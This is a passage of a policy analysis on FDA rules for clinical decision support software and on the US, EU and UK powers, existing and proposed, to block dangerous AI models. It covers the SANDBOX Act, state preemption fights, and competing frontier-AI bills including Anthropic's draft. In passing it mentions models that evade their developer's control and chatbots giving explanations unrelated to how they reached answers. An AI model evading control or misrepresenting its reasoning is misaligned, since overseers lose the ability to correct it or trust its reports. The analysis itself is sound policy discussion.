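The FDA has read the same four conditions in quite different ways. Its final guidance, issued in September 2022, took a much narrower view of the exclusion than its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Software that named one diagnosis or treatment instead of offering options no longer qualified. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the agency also used the advice condition to rule out support for time-critical decisions. TechTarget reported that the list of devices now included tools to predict sepsis, patient deterioration and hospital stays for heart failure, and to flag possible opioid addiction.

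The industry objected strongly to the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it "set a dismal record for pushback". Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

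The FDA's critics had a reasonable argument about the advice condition, which does not mention urgency or how many options the software must offer. The FDA had a stronger argument that nobody can independently review a recommendation without time to read it.

On January 6, 2026, the agency replaced the guidance, and it issued a corrected version on January 29:

| Question | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
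|---|---|---|
| Time-critical alerts | Devices, because they fail the advice condition | Still devices, mainly because they fail the independent-review condition |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | A device | Still fails the advice condition, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Generative AI | Not addressed; it came out two months before ChatGPT | Not addressed; "AI/ML techniques" appear only as a method that makers should disclose |

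Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA also withdrew its guidance on clinical evidence for medical software the next day. Cooley is right about sepsis alarms, which were devices before and still are, though the agency now gives a better legal reason. The change is large for software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

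Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment. Then-commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Federal law requires the FDA to seek comments before it puts guidance with more than minor changes into effect, unless it decides that doing so is not feasible or appropriate. But guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA can easily take back a promise not to enforce. It still considers a program that gives one recommendation a device, and a new commissioner could start enforcing the rules against the program's maker without any new law or regulation.

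### What the exclusion bought and what it cost

The exclusion lets makers sell and update their software without filing anything, and lets hospitals adopt it as soon as it is ready. Soon after the act passed, a lawyer told Inside Health Policy that lighter reporting duties were good for vendors and the whole health system. A doctor who is warned that two drugs interact badly gains nothing from an FDA review of the warning system, which is plainly excluded.

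The main drawback of the exclusion is missing information. Congress required the government to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. The fourth, in December 2024, found more benefits than risks, as the third had. It drew on published studies, interviews, adverse event reports and a month of public comments, but not on regular reports from manufacturers, because makers of excluded software have no duty to send any. Published studies are also more likely to cover products that university hospitals use and have the staff to test. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe. The missing information also makes it hard for the FDA to gather the proof of serious harm it needs to regain authority over a product.

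The unclear boundary causes its own problems. A cautious company may spend money on a filing it didn't need, or give up on a useful product. A bolder one may decide that the law doesn't cover its product and wait for the FDA to object. Guidance alone doesn't remove a product from hospitals. Nearly three years after the FDA listed sepsis prediction among regulated devices, both versions of Epic's model were running in hospitals across the country.

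### Generative AI and proposals to go further

A chatbot that answers doctors' questions may not meet the independent-review condition. A doctor can look up a guideline the chatbot cites, but the chatbot can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. The FDA wants doctors to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which a chatbot's account of its own reasoning may not show. Chatbots that advise patients don't qualify for this exclusion, which covers only advice to professionals.

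In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its paper, which is not guidance, contains 26 questions, including how to test a product's competence before sale, how to monitor it afterwards and how to treat systems that act by themselves (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

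The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI medical devices would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports that approach but wants the FDA not to apply it to software that Congress excluded from the agency's authority. On the Chamber's reading, a chatbot that meets the four conditions for exclusion would face no FDA review, however serious its mistakes could be, unless the agency used its power to reclaim authority over it.

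Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized the system. The bill would allow software to do more than the 2016 act did, but it would not take more authority from the FDA. The 2016 exclusion applies only when a clinician can check the software's advice. An AI that prescribes by itself has no such clinician, so it would remain a device under current law too.

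Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Under his proposal, the FDA would neither treat this AI as a commercial device nor leave it unregulated. This suits hospitals like Michigan's, which have the researchers to test their own models, but it would not help a small hospital that buys its sepsis alert from a vendor.

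## AI oversight powers, existing and proposed, and the ways around them

Congress took away part of the FDA's existing authority over medical software. No American agency has comparable authority over general-purpose AI, the models that can do many kinds of work, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies can release even the most capable of these, known as frontier models, without a government license. Congress therefore has very little agency power to override in this field. It is more important how legislators will design the first powers and what ways around them they will include.

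### Who can stop an AI system in December 2026

Several American agencies can stop an AI system in their field. The FDA can act against a medical device that contains AI, and NHTSA can order a recall of driving software. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, covers most other businesses. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. But Congress did not set up any of these agencies to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

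The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and writes voluntary guidelines. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. FedScoop reports that Congress has never formally authorized the center. A commerce secretary could therefore close it about as easily as rename it.

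President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up what the lobbying firm ML Strategies describes as a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the government gets access to certain models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. Representative Don Beyer complained in a statement on Capitol Releases that the order doesn't explain how officials should respond if they find a threat.

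In September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on in December. By December 31 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

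The government may have more influence in practice than in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House may well wait for its consent. But no statute specifies when officials may withhold that consent, and the next president can abandon the practice.

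States have gone further than Congress in passing AI laws, but not in blocking models. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind.

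The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission test a general-purpose model, demand documents, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models before release. National authorities enforce other parts of the act and can also use older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

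Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily and it has no power to block a release. As in the United States, British regulators for medicines, data protection and online safety can act only within their own fields.

| Body | What it does about general-purpose AI | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
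| CAISI (United States) | Tests models, writes voluntary guidelines | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (United States) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Only for a breach of consumer law |
| California attorney general | Sues developers who don't publish safety frameworks or report incidents | No |
| European Commission | Tests models, demands changes, imposes fines | Yes, once a model is on the market |
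| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Tests models, publishes research | No |

### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a general way around federal rules for companies that use AI. His SANDBOX Act takes its name from the regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets a company try out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. It would work in five steps:

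1. A company that develops or uses an AI product applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names the federal regulations that stand in its way and explains the product's benefits and risks.
2. The office sends the application to each agency that enforces those regulations.
3. The agency has 90 days, with a possible extension, to weigh the benefits against dangers such as harm to health or consumers. If it misses the deadline, the office can assume that it has no objection.
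4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of the White House office, who can overrule the agency.
5. A waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

Step 4 is the biggest departure from the waivers described earlier. The FAA makes the final safety decision when a drone company asks for a waiver, but under Cruz's bill a political appointee would make it. The science office advises the president on policy and is too small to check crash tests or clinical data, so its director would decide appeals with little information beyond the agency's reasons and the company's reply.

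The 90-day deadline resembles the automatic approval clause that a House committee dropped from this year's motor vehicle bill, but that clause allowed a year. An understaffed agency would have to either refuse applications it hadn't properly studied or let them through.

Cruz's supporters, who include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reasonably complain that many federal rules assume a person does the work and that agencies can be very slow to grant exemptions, as General Motors found. A waiver system would also show which rules companies most often find unworkable. Britain's government proposed something similar in October 2025, an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax particular rules for supervised trials.

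The act would change little at first for general-purpose models, because hardly any federal rules apply to them. It would matter most in medicine, transport and finance, where agencies have many rules. If a future regulator issued rules for frontier models, AI companies could ask the White House to waive those too, unless Congress excluded those rules from the act. Congress had not passed the act by December 2026.

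### The moratorium on state AI laws

Other proposals would override the states. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and systems. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had opposed the clause.

The Senate was using a procedure reserved for budget matters, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then rejected it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

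Unlike the cases in earlier sections, this would have been preemption, aimed at other lawmakers. It would still have affected safety much as an override does, since state officials would have lost their powers and no federal agency would have gained any.

The idea kept coming back in different forms:

| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
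| Late 2025 | Attempt to use the annual defense bill | Broad preemption | Left out of the final act |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Three-year preemption of laws on developing AI models | Sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | Override of state AI laws | Under negotiation |
| October 2026 | Bill circulated by Anthropic | Override of some state laws | Anthropic promised to revise it |

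After the defense bill left out preemption of state AI laws, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the defense act did cover how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, and that Congress kept debating preemption.

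The June 2026 version would formally establish CAISI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, 2026) in exchange for preempting state laws. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). FedScoop gives the center's authorized budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

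Opinions differed on how much state law the draft would displace. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's preemption clause as focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the preemption "sweeping". He thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that its preemption made it do more harm than good. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a state law on hiring software would probably survive, while the clause was written for laws like California's rules for frontier developers, which are the ones that deal with catastrophic risk.

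In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and give the federal government power to block models. Preemption had by then become part of a trade for federal regulation, whereas in 2025 its supporters had offered the states nothing in return.

### Legislatures that postpone their own laws

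The EU's AI Act was due to apply its main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

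Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature delayed it to the end of June, and in 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one.

In both places lawmakers changed rules they had written themselves, before anyone had to follow them. No agency had studied a product and reached a decision for the legislature to set aside. Lobbying can shape a postponement as easily as an override, and people go without the promised protection in the meantime. But a postponement can't show whether an expert body was right, because no such body has acted yet.

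### Four proposals for blocking a dangerous model

By late 2026, members of Congress were considering several bills that would give the federal government real power over frontier models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four co-sponsors, only seven weeks after their discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3.

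The fourth proposal came from a company. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of commerce | Commerce Department, through a court |
| What justifies it | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | A model may not be released without approval | Unacceptable danger; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
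| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Some overridden |

The proposals differ mainly in what happens to a model while the government and the company disagree. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, as a new drug does. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or even internal use by making a written finding. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer could presumably sue, but would normally have to stop first. *Anthropic to revise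 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's bill the government would have to convince a court before it could block anything, so the model would remain available until a judge ruled.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill sets thresholds for the size of the danger, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives them. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

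Suppose an evaluator estimates a 10 percent chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down a payment network within a few months, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold, but the loss if it happens would be five times the threshold. The reported wording sets an amount of damage but no minimum probability, so the company's and the government's lawyers would disagree about whether a 10 percent chance is an imminent risk. The MONITOR Act would let the regulator withhold approval while it investigated. The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary block the model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous, a much easier test to meet.

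A court hearing would make officials show their evidence before they stop a company from selling its main product, a power that a president could use for political reasons. But judges are used to assessing harm that has already happened or is clearly about to, and the evidence about a new model is likely to be test results that experts interpret differently. An emergency order that takes effect at once, followed by a prompt hearing, would protect the company nearly as well and keep the model out of use in the meantime.

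### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second claim depends on how far existing powers reach, such as those over exports and national security, and no court has settled whether they let the government block a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* said the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

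Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language at policymakers' request, and didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that circulating a bill is understood as asking for what is in it. Anthropic acknowledged that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

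Mowshowitz would have a point even if Cimino's account is entirely accurate. Congressional staff writing a complicated law often start from a draft someone gives them. A high threshold in that draft can end up in the final act simply because nobody on the staff knows what number should replace it. Anthropic has also asked for more regulation than most companies would accept, so legislators may treat its draft as the strict end of the range.

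### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

All four proposals depend on somebody testing the models well. The SAFE AI Act would put government employees inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers.

Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called the idea one of the most promising suggestions and said a law was needed to make every company accept monitors.

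Anthropic's bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to get a license. The companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

That payment rule prevents the crudest kind of bribery but not the ordinary conflict of interest, because an evaluator can be paid in full for a harsh report and still not be hired again. The problem is worse in a small market. With five frontier developers of similar size, an evaluator that upsets one of them could lose a fifth of its possible income. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the verification organizations were independent of the AI industry. Those reports would detect the problem, but only after some models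 had been through the system.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues for private evaluators in a statement on Capitol Releases. He says that the technology moves faster than any law, so "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and that competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes would adapt sooner. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposal of this type, argues that private assessors would have to build their industry from nothing. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are roughly five frontier developers.

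The institute has the better argument for now. Competition works when there are many customers and quick feedback on quality, and frontier AI has neither. A verifier that misses a rare catastrophic risk will probably look as competent as one that would have caught it, until the catastrophe happens. But the institute also points out that a government requirement to pass a test before release depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. If the center falls behind, companies will complain to Congress about delays, and that kind of complaint produced the automatic approval clause for cars.

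### When the powers would begin

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

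Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but without the safety standards and embedded evaluators meant to supply the evidence for them. During those 18 months, the government would depend on what the companies and their own auditors chose to tell it.

None of these bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three more Senate proposals, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, but gave no timetable for voting on any of them. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

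Hashim and colleagues call it remarkable that none of the three congressional bills would override stronger state laws. Two of the bills have only Democratic sponsors, and the third has one Republican, Maloy, who says she wants Utah and other states to be free to set their own safeguards. Democrats will control the House from January, but a law will still need Republican votes in the Senate or a great deal of pressure on the president. Many Republicans and most AI companies have asked for preemption as a concession since 2025, so a final law may include it.

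### Quick relief and irreversible harm

Supporters of waivers and moratoriums argue that AI changes too fast for ordinary rule-making. A rule that takes three years to write will describe products no longer sold, and a company waiting for an agency to correct the rule will lose its lead. CSIS notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation out of concern that it chills AI development. Different rules in fifty states for the same model would also raise costs, especially for small developers.

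The argument is strong for rules about particular products. If an outdated rule requires a human to sign a form that software has filled in correctly, a two-year waiver risks little, and officials can see the results and withdraw it. The argument is weaker as a reason to let somebody other than the regulator decide, because lawmakers can give the regulator the power to update its own rules quickly. The EU's AI Act does this for one of the numbers in it most likely to become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that figure without new legislation.

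Opponents of overrides stress that some AI harms can't be undone. NHTSA can recall a car with dangerous brakes, but once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and a recall would reach only people willing to comply. A pathogen built with a model's help can't be recalled either. Opponents argue that models posing such risks must be checked before release, and that no lobbyist should be able to get the check suspended for a favored product. The SANDBOX Act has no separate category for irreversible harms, so the White House could weigh them against economic benefits like any other risk.

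The U.S. Congress cannot create a check that lobbying can never suspend, because a later Congress can repeal any law it passes. It can only make suspension harder, for instance by keeping catastrophic risks out of a general waiver program. That protection can also do harm if the regulator is wrong. A frontier model can help find new medicines or fix insecure software, and an official who blocks one for a year may cause deaths that nobody traces back to the decision, as the FDA's critics say of delayed drugs. The stricter the power, the more important it is that a company can get a fast hearing from someone who understands the evidence and is independent of both the company and the regulator.
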